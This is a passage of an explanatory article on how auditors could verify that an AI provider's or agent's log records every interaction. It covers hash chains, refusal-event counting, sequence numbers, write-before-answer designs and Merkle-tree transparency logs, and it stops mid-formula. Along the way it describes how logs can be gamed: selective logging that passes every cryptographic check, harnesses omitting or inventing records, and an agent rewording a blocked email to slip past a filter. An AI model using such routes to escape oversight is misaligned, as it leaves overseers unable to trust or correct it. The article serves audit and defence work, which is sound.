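# Proving that an AI provider logged every interaction and not a chosen subset

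## What it means for an AI provider's log to be complete

An AI provider is a company that runs an AI system and keeps a log, a time-ordered record of the requests the system received and what it did in response. A request and the answer or action it produced make up one interaction. When something goes wrong, the log is often the only account of what the system did. An investigator will start with the log to find out whether a chatbot gave dangerous advice, or which instruction led an agent (an AI system that acts through other software) to email a confidential file.

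An investigator has to establish both the integrity and the completeness of the log. Integrity means that nobody has changed, removed or reordered the entries already in it. Completeness means that every interaction the log is supposed to cover has an entry. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) treats these as separate requirements, calling for a record of a model's whole life, from training to monitoring, and for entries that nobody can alter undetected. It also reports that organisations often never captured the records an inquiry later needs. Cryptography deals well with alteration but helps much less when a record was never made.

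### Hashes, signatures and chains

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, which serves as a fingerprint. The *Hash function* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, lists two properties that an approved function must have: nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given output, or two different inputs that produce the same output. Changing even one comma in a document changes its hash. A provider that publishes a file's hash therefore commits itself to that file without revealing it, because it cannot feasibly produce a different file with the same hash later.

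A hash does not show who computed it, but a digital signature can. The signer computes the signature from the data with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Chen, Moody and colleagues note in *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* that in a dispute, the recipient can also show a third party that the signature came from the claimed signer, who cannot easily disown it afterwards.

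A hash chain applies hashing to a whole log. Write $e_i$ for the i-th entry, $H$ for the hash function and $||$ for joining two pieces of data end to end. Each link is then

$h_i = H(h_{i-1} || e_i)$

where $h_0$ is an agreed starting value. For a log of three entries the provider computes $h_1$ from $h_0$ and $e_1$, then $h_2$ from $h_1$ and $e_2$, then $h_3$ from $h_2$ and $e_3$. Suppose it hands $h_3$ to an auditor that evening. A month later it delivers the entries, having cut an awkward sentence from $e_1$. The auditor recomputes the chain and gets a different $h_1$. Because $h_1$ went into $h_2$, that differs too, and so does $h_3$, although the provider left the second and third entries alone. The result does not match the value the auditor has held for a month. Deleting $e_2$ or swapping two entries would produce the same mismatch.

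All of this depends on the auditor having received $h_3$ early and from outside the log. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI-assisted genome design, acknowledges that whoever controls both its audit log and the checking can rewrite the chain from any point and recompute everything after it. A chain with its last entries removed is still valid, so the auditor needs to hold the number of entries as well as the last hash.

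Now suppose the provider never writes the second entry. It chains $e_1$ directly to $e_3$ and hands over the resulting hash the same evening. A month later, all of the auditor's checks pass, even though the log contains only two of the three interactions.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) chains together records of an agent's actions and regularly posts hashes of them to a public blockchain. In tests on synthetic workloads, the full system caught every attempt to edit, delete or reorder entries, or to show different histories to different people. But the paper lists completeness as an "explicit non-goal", because the recorder can protect only the events that reach it. A similar proposal, *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), aims to protect "selected critical records", which leaves open who selects them.

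### How auditors test for what is missing

Financial auditors faced this problem long before AI providers existed. ISA 315, an international auditing standard, sets out the assertions that a company implicitly makes when it presents its accounts. Two of them, occurrence and completeness, correspond to the two halves of the problem here. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, defines occurrence as meaning that the recorded transactions really happened and belong to the company, and completeness as meaning that all transactions that should have been recorded were recorded.

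Auditors test the occurrence and completeness of sales in opposite directions. To test occurrence, an auditor picks entries from the sales ledger and traces each one back to an invoice, a dispatch note and a customer's order. To test completeness, the auditor picks a sample of orders and traces each one forward to see whether it reached the ledger. An auditor who starts from the ledger can check every line in it and never find a sale that the company left out. In its recent reviews of auditors' work, ACCA lists drawing sales samples from the company's own ledger reports as a common deficiency, and suggests starting from till rolls or sales orders instead.

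Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, apply the distinction to AI. In their example, a firm's document agent sends emails. The agent's log is signed and chained, passes verification, and lists three external emails with attachments. The firm's mail gateway, the server through which every outgoing email must pass, recorded four. Only comparing the log with the gateway's records reveals the fourth email, and the comparison doesn't show why the log lacks it. The agent may have sent it outside the logged path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account.

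A shop's auditor can compare the shop's records with customers' orders and bank statements, which are kept whether or not anyone plans an audit. Zhao and colleagues point out that an agent's log has no such counterpart by default, because nothing else records each action. They also prove, under an explicit model, that no check that uses only the audited party's own records can confirm a claim that depends on those records being complete.

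### Five ways for an entry to be missing

What an auditor reads can fall short of what happened in several ways.

- The provider never wrote the entry, through a fault, a design choice or a decision to hide something.
- The provider wrote the entry and later lost it.
- The provider shows the entry to some people and shows others a version of the log without it.
- The provider replaced the entry with a different one.
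- The entry sits in the log, but the provider does not show it to the auditor.

Hash chains bear mainly on loss and replacement, and only where an outsider already holds a hash that covers the original entry.

A log can be incomplete without anyone acting in bad faith. In September 2024, a bug in one of Microsoft's internal monitoring programs interrupted the upload of log data, and the company lost several weeks of the cloud security logs that customers use to spot intrusions, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs*. An outsider may not be able to tell a gap like this from a deliberate one.

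### Complete with respect to what?

No one can check the claim "We log everything" until the provider specifies what it covers. Zhao and colleagues call a claim auditable only when it specifies in advance the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. To claim completeness, the provider must specify at least the unit, the period and the systems.

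It is hard to decide what a log should count as one event. A user may send an agent one instruction, and the agent may make forty calls to other software before it replies. A provider could count that as one event or forty-one. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) would count the actions that might be relevant to a policy: calls to tools, requests to outside services, file operations, database queries, approvals and handovers between agents. They find that existing records often omit retries and fallbacks, which can matter a great deal. For example, if a filter blocks an email and the agent then rewords and sends it, a log that omits the blocked attempt makes the email look as if it went out the first time.

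A claim that a log is complete has to specify which fields each entry must hold, because an entry can be present and still lack the fact that matters. In 2025 a security researcher found a gap in the audit records of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the company's office assistant. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* describes it as file access without an audit log entry. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) explains more exactly that Copilot could use a file's contents while the audit event for that interaction did not name the file. Counting interactions would not have revealed the gap, because the event was logged and only the record of the file access was missing. Microsoft fixed the fault in August 2025.

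The period a log covers raises smaller questions, but a provider can still exploit them to hide interactions. A request may arrive two seconds before midnight and be answered three seconds after. If the first day's log counts interactions by when they were answered and the second day's counts them by when they arrived, neither will include it. Interactions that span midnight are common when agents work for hours. Accountants have a separate assertion, called cut-off, that each transaction is recorded in the correct period.

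A claim that a log is complete also depends on which systems it covers. A provider's model may answer the public through a chat service, other companies' software through a programming interface, and its own staff through internal tools, while agents built on it make calls to outside services. A log can be complete for the chat service and contain nothing on staff use. Legal definitions do not settle which systems to include either. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the EU's AI Act excludes research, testing and development on a system before its release or first use, except for testing in real-world conditions. A provider that adopted the Act's scope could truthfully call its log complete even if much of what its staff did with an unreleased model went unrecorded.

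### A million interactions, a thousand missing

Suppose a provider handles 1,000,000 interactions in one day and logs all but 1,000. It claims that the log is complete for that calendar day and for all four kinds of use: public chat, the API, agents' tool calls and staff use. It signs and chains the 999,000 entries and gives an outside auditor the final hash at midnight.

The auditor picks 1,000 log entries at random and traces each to a real request. All 1,000 pass, and so would the full 999,000, because every entry in the log is genuine. One in every thousand of the day's interactions is missing from the log, but the auditor has no list of interactions from another source to compare it with.

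If a provider handles a million interactions a day and its log omits 0.1 percent of them, a thousand are missing. That may well be tolerable if the cause was a server failing for a minute and a half. But if the provider chose which thousand to omit, it could leave out every dangerous answer of the day and still report that it had logged 99.9 percent of its traffic.

### What European law requires

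The best-known legal duty to log AI systems would not expose a provider that logged only a chosen subset of interactions. Article 12 of the AI Act, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The logging must allow the recording of events relevant to identifying when the system presents a risk or has been substantially modified, to the provider's monitoring after the system reaches the market, and to monitoring of its operation by the organisation that uses it. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database. Those logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

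The duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, applies it from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use (the Act's Annex III) and from 2 August 2028 to those in products that EU safety law already covers (Annex I). A system on the market before its date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Many general chat services may never fall under Article 12, because high-risk status depends on the use or the product.

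Where the duty applies, the parties under scrutiny keep the records. Related articles require providers and the organisations that use their systems to keep the logs under their own control for at least six months, according to the record-keeping guide from Spain's AI supervisor (AESIA, 2025). The guide is not binding and leaves each organisation to work out which records it needs. Article 12 names no independent record that a regulator could compare with the logs. A provider could satisfy its wording with a system that is able to record every relevant event, and an outsider still couldn't tell whether the system had recorded them all on a given day.

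There are four views on what would show that a log is complete. The first is that the provider's own records can suffice if they have enough structure that a gap would be noticeable. Under the second, modelled on Certificate Transparency (the system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites), the provider would publish commitments to its entries in a log that outsiders can check for removals. Under the third, users and the services an AI calls would receive signed receipts so that they could look for their own interactions in the log. Under the fourth, someone other than the provider would record interactions at a point they must all pass through, such as the data centre's network cables.

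## Checks that rely only on the provider's own records

An auditor can find gaps in a log if its entries imply that other entries exist. An invoice numbered 18 implies an invoice numbered 17, and a dispatch note implies an order. If an AI provider builds such links into its log, an auditor can look for broken ones without asking users or other companies for anything. The provider could start with its existing systems, and no conversation would have to leave the company.

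### The Grok images

The best-known proposal of this kind grew out of a scandal over sexualized images made with Grok, an AI chatbot from Elon Musk's companies. In December 2025 the companies let every user of the social network X edit photographs with Grok, so users could take a picture of a real person and type "remove her clothes". AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) reports an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a watchdog group, that Grok then produced about three million sexualized images in eleven days, of which some 23,000 appeared to depict children. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) gives a more cautious figure of at least 1.8 million, counting only images of women.

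In January X announced that it would block such images in places where they are illegal. Nine reporters then tested Grok and found that it still sometimes made sexualized pictures of people, even after they told it that those people had not consented (Reuters, *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images*, 2026). Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November 2026. SpaceX's AI subsidiary replied that it acted promptly to tighten its protections when people found ways to misuse the tool (Rankin, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI*, 2026).

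Outsiders could estimate how many images Grok made because it posted them publicly on X. They could not count the requests it refused, because only the user who made the request saw the refusal. They therefore could not check whether refusals rose on the day the company says it tightened its protections.

### Counting attempts against outcomes

*Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) cites the Grok episode as the reason for a standard way to record refusals. The paper is an Internet-Draft from January 2026. Anyone may submit such a working document to the IETF, the body that sets internet standards, and it has no official standing.

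Under Kamimura's rule, the system makes two entries for each request. When the request arrives, the system must write an ATTEMPT before any safety check begins. This entry holds an identifier, the time, the type of input and a hash of the prompt, but never the prompt itself. After handling the request, the system writes one outcome: DENY if it refused, GENERATE if it produced something, or ERROR if it failed. The outcome carries the attempt's identifier. The provider signs both entries and should register them with a log that another party runs.

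Write $A$ for the number of attempts in the log and $D$, $G$ and $E$ for the numbers of refusals, generations and errors. If every attempt has exactly one outcome, then

$A = D + G + E$

The auditor should match attempts to outcomes by identifier as well as compare totals. If a bug gave one attempt two outcomes and another attempt none, the totals would still agree.

The rule makes selective logging harder because the provider must record each attempt before its own filter has judged the request, and must then report an outcome to the auditor. If it logged interactions only after they ended, it would already know which ones were embarrassing. To hide an image under this rule, the provider needs special code that keeps certain requests away from the logger, and engineers have to write that code and keep quiet about it. That is a much bigger step than neglecting to log something, and far harder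 to explain as an accident if it is discovered.

Suppose a provider receives 1,000 requests for images in an hour. It refuses 180, fulfils 810 and fails on 10. It would rather nobody asked about 50 of the images it made, so it considers which records to delete.

| What the provider deletes | Attempts left | Outcomes left | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 180 + 810 + 10 = 1,000 | Every attempt has one outcome |
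| 50 outcomes | 1,000 | 180 + 760 + 10 = 950 | 50 attempts have no outcome |
| 50 attempts | 950 | 180 + 810 + 10 = 1,000 | 50 outcomes refer to attempts that are not there |
| 50 attempts and their outcomes | 950 | 180 + 760 + 10 = 950 | Every attempt has one outcome |

An auditor would notice if the provider deleted only one half of each pair. If it deleted both halves, the sum would hold again and every identifier would match. The provider would also look slightly better, because its refusal rate would rise from 18 percent to 18.9 percent.

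If an outsider already holds a hash that covers the deleted entries, the deletion can be detected. But the provider could have avoided this by never logging the fifty pairs. The rule about writing the attempt first does not prevent this, because the provider writes the timestamps and nobody outside the company can see the order in which its servers act. It could hold each attempt in memory for the few seconds that an image takes, look at the result, and then write both entries or neither. Kamimura allows basic deployments to register their entries with the outside log once a day, which would give such a provider up to a day to decide.

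Kamimura states that the draft makes logged refusals auditable but cannot detect a system that "bypasses logging entirely". Detecting an attempt that the provider never logged would require something outside the draft, such as attested hardware, which can prove to outsiders which program a processor is running.

Two months later, Yamakawa (2026) claimed much more for the same count in *Verifiable AI Provenance (VAP) Framework and Legal AI Profile (LAP)*, which proposes a general scheme for high-risk AI and a version for software that lawyers use. In that version the provider keeps separate counts for legal questions, document drafting and fact-checking. The abstract describes the count as "guaranteeing no selective logging", and the body calls it a mathematical guarantee. Kamimura's draft contradicts this claim, although both authors list the VeritasChain Standards Organization as an affiliation.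 The last row of the table shows that Kamimura is right, because the count only guarantees something about attempts that are in the log, and a provider that logs selectively will leave the others out.

In Yamakawa's version, an attempt that still has no outcome after a grace period of at most five minutes should count as a violation. But Yamakawa also lets the system write a synthetic timeout error at that point "to maintain the invariant". If the system delivered an answer and then lost the record of it, the log will show an error, the count will balance, and the auditor will have no reason to look further. An auditor who uses this scheme should therefore count the synthetic errors separately and ask about them.

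### Numbering the entries

Numbering log entries in sequence can reveal a missing record that the count does not detect. If the log contains entries 4,017 and 4,019 but not 4,018, a whole record is missing, whatever it contained.

*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla et al., 2026) builds numbering into a design for investigating groups of AI agents. It places recorders, called witnesses, at five points an agent must pass to act: when it calls a model, uses a tool, sends a message to another agent, writes to memory or delegates a task. Each witness numbers the entries on each of its channels and chains them with hashes. If an entry arrives numbered two higher than the last, the system can raise an alarm while the agents are still running.

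The guarantee covers only the channels that have a witness. Sardianos and colleagues handle this limit well by requiring whoever deploys the system to seal and publish, before it starts, a list of the channels that witnesses cover and the known ones that they do not. An investigator can then distinguish missing evidence from evidence that nobody planned to collect.

Whether a missing entry leaves a gap depends on who assigns the numbers, and when. A restaurant that numbers its order slips by hand can skip an order and give the next one its number, but with pre-numbered pads it has to account for every missing slip. In *HANSARD*, the agents are the suspects and do not control the witnesses, so an agent cannot take back a number. A provider that runs the witnesses itself can leave out an interaction without advancing the counter, so no gap appears. Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that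 a recorder that takes part in the deception cannot be defeated inside one organisation's systems, and that a design can at most make its records conflict with someone else's.

Numbering also fails to reveal entries removed from the end of the log, because a gap is visible only when a later entry follows it. If a log runs from 1 to 5,000 and the last forty entries are removed, the remaining entries run from 1 to 4,960 without a break. As with a hash chain, only someone outside the provider who had noted how far the log went could detect the removal.

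### No answer before its record

Crashes are the most common way to lose the newest log entries. Many systems answer first and write the log a moment later, because waiting for a disk is slow, so a server that fails loses any entries it has not yet written. The remedy is to store each record safely before sending the answer, and to send the user an error message instead if the record cannot be stored.

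In November 2026, Shaw measured how well this works (*No Decision Without a Record*, 2026). Shaw's test system, Oathpost, is a service that AI agents consult before they use a tool. It checks each call against a policy and replies with a decision, such as allow or deny. Before it replies, it adds the decision to a hash chain in a database and waits for the database to confirm that the entry is on disk.

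Shaw tested the service in 70 runs, sending about 30 requests a second for 75 seconds each time, for a total of 155,946 requests. Five runs had no fault. In the other 65, Shaw introduced one of 13 kinds of fault in the middle of the run, using each kind five times. The faults included killing or freezing the database, cutting or slowing the network, filling the storage and killing the service itself. The software that sent the requests kept its own list of the replies it received, and after each run a checker compared this list with the chain.

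The service returned 125,112 decisions, and each was in the chain exactly once. Another 29,166 requests got an error message, and 1,668 got no reply.

A checker that finds nothing may be unable to detect losses, so Shaw also ran a control with delayed writing, in which the database confirms an entry before saving it to disk. Shaw killed the database in each of five runs. Every run lost at least one decision that the service had already returned, for a total of 7. All five chains still verified because the lost entries were the newest ones. In practice, an agent could pay out a refund with permission, and the record of that permission could be lost.

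Faults did cause errors in the other direction. In 287 cases the chain held a decision that never reached the client, usually because one side had timed out, and 4,548 decisions arrived more than two seconds after the request, by which time a real client would have stopped waiting. An auditor should therefore read such a log as a list of what the service decided, because it overstates what the agents went on to do.

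The guarantee slows the service. Even at low load, writing the entry took about 45 percent of the time that the server spent on each decision. Entries in a chain must be written one at a time, and each one held up the rest for about 13 milliseconds. One customer's chain could sustain a median of 58.5 decisions a second while returning 99 percent of replies within half a second. Four customers with separate chains together reached about three times the peak rate of a single one. These figures come from one laptop. Waiting for the disk accounted for only about 2.5 of the 13 milliseconds. Most of the delay came from traffic between the service and its database and, probably, from preparing each entry. When Shaw added a tenth of a second to each round trip between the service and the database, the service handled roughly one decision a second.

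A provider with a million interactions a day averages fewer than 12 a second, so even this modest setup could keep up except at peak times. A provider a thousand times larger would have to split its log into many chains, and the newest entries in each chain could be lost.

Shaw assumes that the operator is honest and that every action goes through the service. An auditor checking whether a provider has hidden something can't safely assume either. A dishonest operator could delete the newest entries before a signed checkpoint covers them, and in Shaw's exports several hundred entries at a time were not yet covered. It could also answer some requests through a route that bypasses the log. The checker found the seven lost decisions only because the clients had kept their own list, and an auditor with only the chain would have passed all five runs.

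### Two histories with the same log

In an Internet-Draft that Shaw quotes, K. Zhang writes that "no check of records can answer" whether every relevant action left a record. Zhao and colleagues published a proof of a similar limit in October 2026, which begins with a model of who writes what.

- The audited party writes its own records and may sign them. It may leave out an action, but it never records one that did not happen.
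- Independent writers, such as a mail gateway that another team runs, record accurately whatever passes through them. The audited party cannot alter or forge their records.
- A world is one possible history of the period, including all the records that people made of it, that fits the first two assumptions.

An auditor tests a claim of the form "every action within the scope met the policy" by applying a rule that reads certain records and returns one of three verdicts: supported, contradicted or undecidable. The rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

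Suppose the provider with the fifty images claims that it refused every request to undress a person in a photograph. In World 1, it received 950 requests that hour, refused every request of that kind, and logged everything. In World 2, it did the same with those 950 requests, but it also fulfilled fifty other requests to undress someone and didn't log them. The claim is true only in World 1, but the logs are identical in both worlds, including every hash.

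By Lemma 1, if a sound rule is given the same records in two worlds, but the claim is true in only one of them, the rule must return "undecidable" in both.

1. The verdict depends only on the records, so the rule returns the same verdict in both worlds.
2. "Supported" would be wrong in World 2, and "contradicted" would be wrong in World 1.
3. A sound rule is never wrong, so it can return neither, and only "undecidable" is left.

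Corollary 1 shows that a sound rule never returns "supported" if, in every world, one more forbidden action could have taken place without changing the independent records that the rule reads. If the claim is false in a given world, "supported" is wrong. If the claim is true, there is a second world that differs only in one forbidden action, which the audited party leaves out of its log. The claim is false in the second world but the records are the same, so by Lemma 1 the verdict is "undecidable". A rule that reads only the provider's own records always meets the corollary's condition, because there are no independent records for the extra action to change. Such a rule therefore can't be sound and also return "supported".

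Corollary 3 answers the objection that the log is signed, chained and checked against a hash that an outsider holds. An action that was never logged does not affect the signatures or hashes, as with the unwritten second entry in the earlier three-entry chain. The two worlds remain indistinguishable, so Corollary 1 still applies.

The other devices fail for the same reason. In World 2 the provider records neither the attempts nor the outcomes, so the two counts still match. It does not number the fifty requests, so the sequence has no gap. It sends the fifty images by a route that does not require a record to be written first. The argument also applies to the claim that the log contains every interaction, which is true in World 1 and false in World 2.

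How much this proves depends on the assumptions. The argument doesn't need the assumption that the provider cannot invent actions, because a provider that could would leave the auditor with even more possible worlds to tell apart. The demand for soundness is more open to challenge. Auditors seldom work to a standard of never being wrong, and one might judge World 2 unlikely, perhaps because hiding fifty images would require too many engineers to stay silent. That judgment may be reasonable, but it rests on the auditor's beliefs about the company, since the log is the same in both worlds and cannot make either one more likely.

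The most important assumption is that an unlogged interaction could happen without leaving a trace in any record outside the provider's control. Any method that might support the claim that the log is complete has to ensure that such an interaction would leave a trace in an outside record.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that one genuine log entry can be enough to contradict a provider's claim, provided that the records of what was permitted are complete. For example, if a provider says it would never make a certain image, an auditor can disprove this by finding that image in the log. But the log can never prove the provider's claim, so a provider with something to hide has a good reason to leave the entry out.

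### A hash chain over a false record

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried the same thing on real software. They studied harnesses, the programs that pass messages between an AI model and its tools and record what happened. They added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a coding assistant, and then altered aider to write false entries as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced.

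The hash chain verified on all 28. Dai and colleagues had also kept a second log, outside the harness, of everything that passed between the harness and the model. They checked the harness's record against this log for anything omitted or invented, and the check flagged all 28.

Neither half of the result is surprising. A program that hashes whatever it writes will produce a valid chain even if the records are false. The comparison was tested on false entries that Dai and colleagues had planted themselves, and they describe this as the easiest of their tests. In a harder test, which provides stronger evidence, they fixed the rules of comparison in advance, collected new runs with another company's model, and altered 66 of the records in one place each. The comparison found 64 of the alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 untouched records.

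They also tested whether a careful reader could do without the second log, by asking two AI models whether each of aider's records was a faithful account of the run. The first model called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. The second called 8 of the 14 unfaithful, and 11 of 14 honest ones, so both were in effect guessing. They caught more of the 14 records with invented sentences, flagging 14 and 11 of them. A reader can question an invented sentence, but a record can still read smoothly when a reply is missing.

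Dai and colleagues found one omission that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends several in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model again, recording neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of its 28 runs with one model, the records lacked calls that the model had made. Each record looked complete, and Dai and colleagues noticed the gaps only because they had the outside log. They also examined the code of sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

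In these tests the harness was the suspect, so the model provider's records could serve as an independent check. The provider's stored copies of 708 calls matched the outside log byte for byte. When people suspect the provider itself of leaving interactions out, its own copies cannot prove that it logged them all.

### Crashes, carelessness and later deletion

Kamimura designed the attempt-and-outcome rule for a provider that intends to log everything but may have bugs or suffer a break-in. Checks of this kind are well worth having for such a provider.

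A server might fail for a minute and a half while a thousand requests come in. If the provider logs each interaction only at the end, all thousand are lost and nobody knows how many there were. If it logs each attempt first, every request under way when the server failed appears as a timestamped attempt without an outcome. If it also withholds each answer until the record is stored, users who arrive during the failure get an error message, and no answer goes unlogged.

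Carelessness, where someone wants the records but does not know they are missing, tends to leave gaps that counts and sequence numbers reveal. When Microsoft lost several weeks of its customers' security logs in 2024, sequence numbers assigned at each source would have shown how many entries were missing as soon as the uploads resumed. SWE-agent would have kept the missing tool calls if it had recorded each reply before deciding whether to accept it. Shaw mentions two more cases. Open Policy Agent, a popular tool for enforcing access rules, discards its oldest waiting log entries when its buffer fills up. A company that ran a gateway for several AI models found that its first system for delayed logging had been losing data without warning.

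Hash chains are most useful against deletion after logging, as long as someone other than the provider holds a recent hash. The provider can then delete undetected only what it has logged since it last shared a hash. Bindschaedler and colleagues posted a hash to a public blockchain after every hundred events, for $2.30 per 100,000 events. A provider that does the same with a busy log has only seconds or minutes to delete an interaction undetected, and it will rarely know by then which answers a journalist or a court will ask about.

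## Publishing an append-only log, as Certificate Transparency does

A hash chain protects an entry only once someone outside the company holds a hash that covers it. If only one auditor holds the hashes, everyone else has to trust that auditor. A provider could instead commit its interactions to a public append-only log, where it can add entries but cannot remove or alter any without detection. Certificate Transparency has used such logs for website certificates since 2013, and several proposals for AI borrow its design.

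### False certificates

A browser connecting to a bank must check that the encryption key it receives belongs to the bank. The bank's site therefore presents a certificate signed by a company called a certificate authority, which vouches for the key. Browsers accept certificates from many authorities, and in general any of them can issue a certificate for any website, so one authority with poor security endangers every site.

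In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued certificates for websites whose owners had not requested them. An attacker who holds such a certificate and controls the network can pose as the real site without triggering a browser warning. There was no public list of issued certificates, so a site's owner could learn of a false one only by luck.

Engineers at Google began work on a remedy the same year. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) describes public logs that are meant to hold every certificate and that anyone can check. Before issuing a certificate, an authority sends a preliminary version to a log. The log's operator checks that it comes from a recognised authority, which keeps out spam, and immediately returns an inclusion promise, a signed promise to add the certificate to the log by a deadline, currently 24 hours. The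 authority includes this promise in the finished certificate, and browsers reject any certificate that lacks a valid promise.

Anyone may run a monitor, a program that downloads every new entry and searches for particular names. If the bank's monitor finds a certificate that the bank never ordered, the bank can ask the authority to revoke it.

If the log operators keep their promises, any certificate a browser accepts becomes public within a day. An authority can still issue a false certificate, so the site's owner has to find it in the logs and get the authority to revoke it. The design uses a tree of hashes to let outsiders check the log operators.

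### A tree over eight interactions

To confirm one entry in a hash chain, an outsider who holds only the final hash needs every entry that came after it. A Merkle tree arranges the hashes so that the outsider needs only a few of them.

Suppose an AI provider logs eight interactions, $e_1$ to $e_8$. The log's operator first hashes each one to make a leaf:

$L_i = H(0x00 || e_i)$

It then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair to make a node. For two hashes $x$ and $y$, the node above them is

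$H(0x01 || x || y)$

Eight leaves give four nodes, then two, then one, which is the root. In the diagram, N14 covers entries 1 to 4, and R8 is the root over all eight.

```
                          R8
               ___________|___________
              |                       |
             N14                     N58
         _____|_____             _____|_____
        |           |           |           |
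       N12         N34         N56         N78
      __|__       __|__       __|__       __|__
     |     |     |     |     |     |     |     |
     L1    L2    L3    L4    L5    L6    L7    L8
```

The single-byte prefixes 0x00 and 0x01 distinguish leaves from nodes. Without them, a dishonest operator could join $L_1$ and $L_2$ into a 64-byte string and pass it off as an entry, because the hash of that string would equal $N_{12}$.

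The number of entries need not be a power of two. The operator splits off the first $k$ entries, where $k$ is the largest power of two smaller than the list's length, and builds a tree over each part in the same way. Three entries split into two and one, so their root is $R_3 = H(0x01 || N_{12} || L_3)$. The root over the first four entries is $N_{14}$.

Periodically, the operator signs the current root together with the number of entries and the time. The result, called a tree head, commits the operator to every entry in the log and to their order. Changing one letter of $e_6$ would change $L_6$, $N_{56}$, $N_{58}$ and $R_8$.

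### Proving that an entry is in the log

Suppose an auditor has a copy of $e_6$ and the tree head for eight entries, and wants to know whether $e_6$ is in the log. The operator sends an inclusion proof consisting of the hashes $L_5$, $N_{78}$ and $N_{14}$. The auditor then computes hashes up the tree, starting from $e_6$.

1. Hash the entry to get $L_6 = H(0x00 || e_6)$.
2. Combine it with the first hash to get $N_{56} = H(0x01 || L_5 || L_6)$.
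3. Combine that with the second hash to get $N_{58} = H(0x01 || N_{56} || N_{78})$.
4. Combine that with the third hash to get $H(0x01 || N_{14} || N_{58})$, and compare the result with the root in the tree head.

If they match, $e_6$ is the sixth entry under that tree head. The operator could not have made up three hashes that lead from some other text to the same root, because that would require two inputs with the same hash. The auditor never sees the other seven interactions.

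The proof shows that the log held exactly this entry at this position when the operator signed the tree head. Like a valid hash chain, it doesn't show that the entry is true.

### Proving that the log has only grown

An auditor who returns a week later will find a new tree head. A consistency proof shows whether the operator has only added entries to the earlier log.

The easiest case is growth from four entries to eight. The auditor holds the old root, $N_{14}$. The operator sends a single hash, $N_{58}$, and the auditor checks that $H(0x01 || N_{14} || N_{58})$ equals the new root. The old root is a node of the new tree, so the first four entries must be unchanged.

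Proving growth from three entries to eight takes more work, because the old root $R_3$ does not appear in the new tree. The operator sends the four hashes $L_3$, $L_4$, $N_{12}$ and $N_{58}$.

1. The auditor rebuilds the old root from two of them, as $H(0x01 || N_{12} || L_3)$, and checks it against the old tree head.
2. The auditor then combines $L_3$ and $L_4$ into $N_{34}$, combines $N_{12}$ and $N_{34}$ into $N_{14}$, combines $N_{14}$ and $N_{58}$ into a root, and checks it against the new tree head.

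Both checks use the same $N_{12}$ and $L_3$, which together fix the first three entries. If the operator had deleted $e_2$ during the week and moved the later entries up, the hash of the first two entries would be different in the new tree, and no single value of $N_{12}$ could satisfy both checks.

A consistency proof shows that the new log begins with exactly the old entries in the old order. It reveals nothing about their contents. It also doesn't prove that other people received the same tree heads, because an operator could keep two append-only logs and show them to different people.

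As with a hash chain, neither proof reveals an interaction that the provider never submitted. If the provider answered nine requests but submitted only eight, every proof over those eight would still be valid, and the tree would have no gap where the ninth was left out.

### The size of the proofs

Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. For a log with 1,048,576 (2^20) entries, the proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. A consistency proof for a log of that size needs at most 21 hashes, by the formula that Laurie and colleagues give.

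Certificate Transparency uses nearly the same tree as the one Crosby and Wallach describe in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*. They tested a prototype on a log of 80 million events. It needed 3 kilobytes to prove that one event was in the log, while a hash chain might need 800 megabytes.

*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes a log of this type built for AI agents that run on a person's own computer. With 10,000 entries, an inclusion proof took 448 bytes, and the system recorded about 400 actions a second. These figures suggest that data size and speed are no great obstacle. A provider with a million interactions a day would publish about 32 megabytes of hashes a day, and one with a billion would publish about 32 gigabytes.

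Small proofs matter because a log deters tampering only if people check it. Crosby and Wallach point out that an operator who knows nobody will check a particular event can alter it without being caught. A check that needs less than a kilobyte of data could run in the background on a phone. Only a few specialists would have the resources to check a hash chain.

### What an AI log entry would hold

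A website shows its certificate to every visitor, so a log can publish the whole certificate. Conversations with a chatbot may include medical questions or company secrets. The provider would therefore publish a cryptographic commitment to each interaction and keep the text private until an auditor or a court asked for it.

A plain hash isn't always enough to hide the text. Many prompts are short and common, and an outsider could hash thousands of likely ones and look for matches in the log. The provider can prevent this by choosing a fresh random string $r$ for each interaction and publishing

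$c = H(r || e)$

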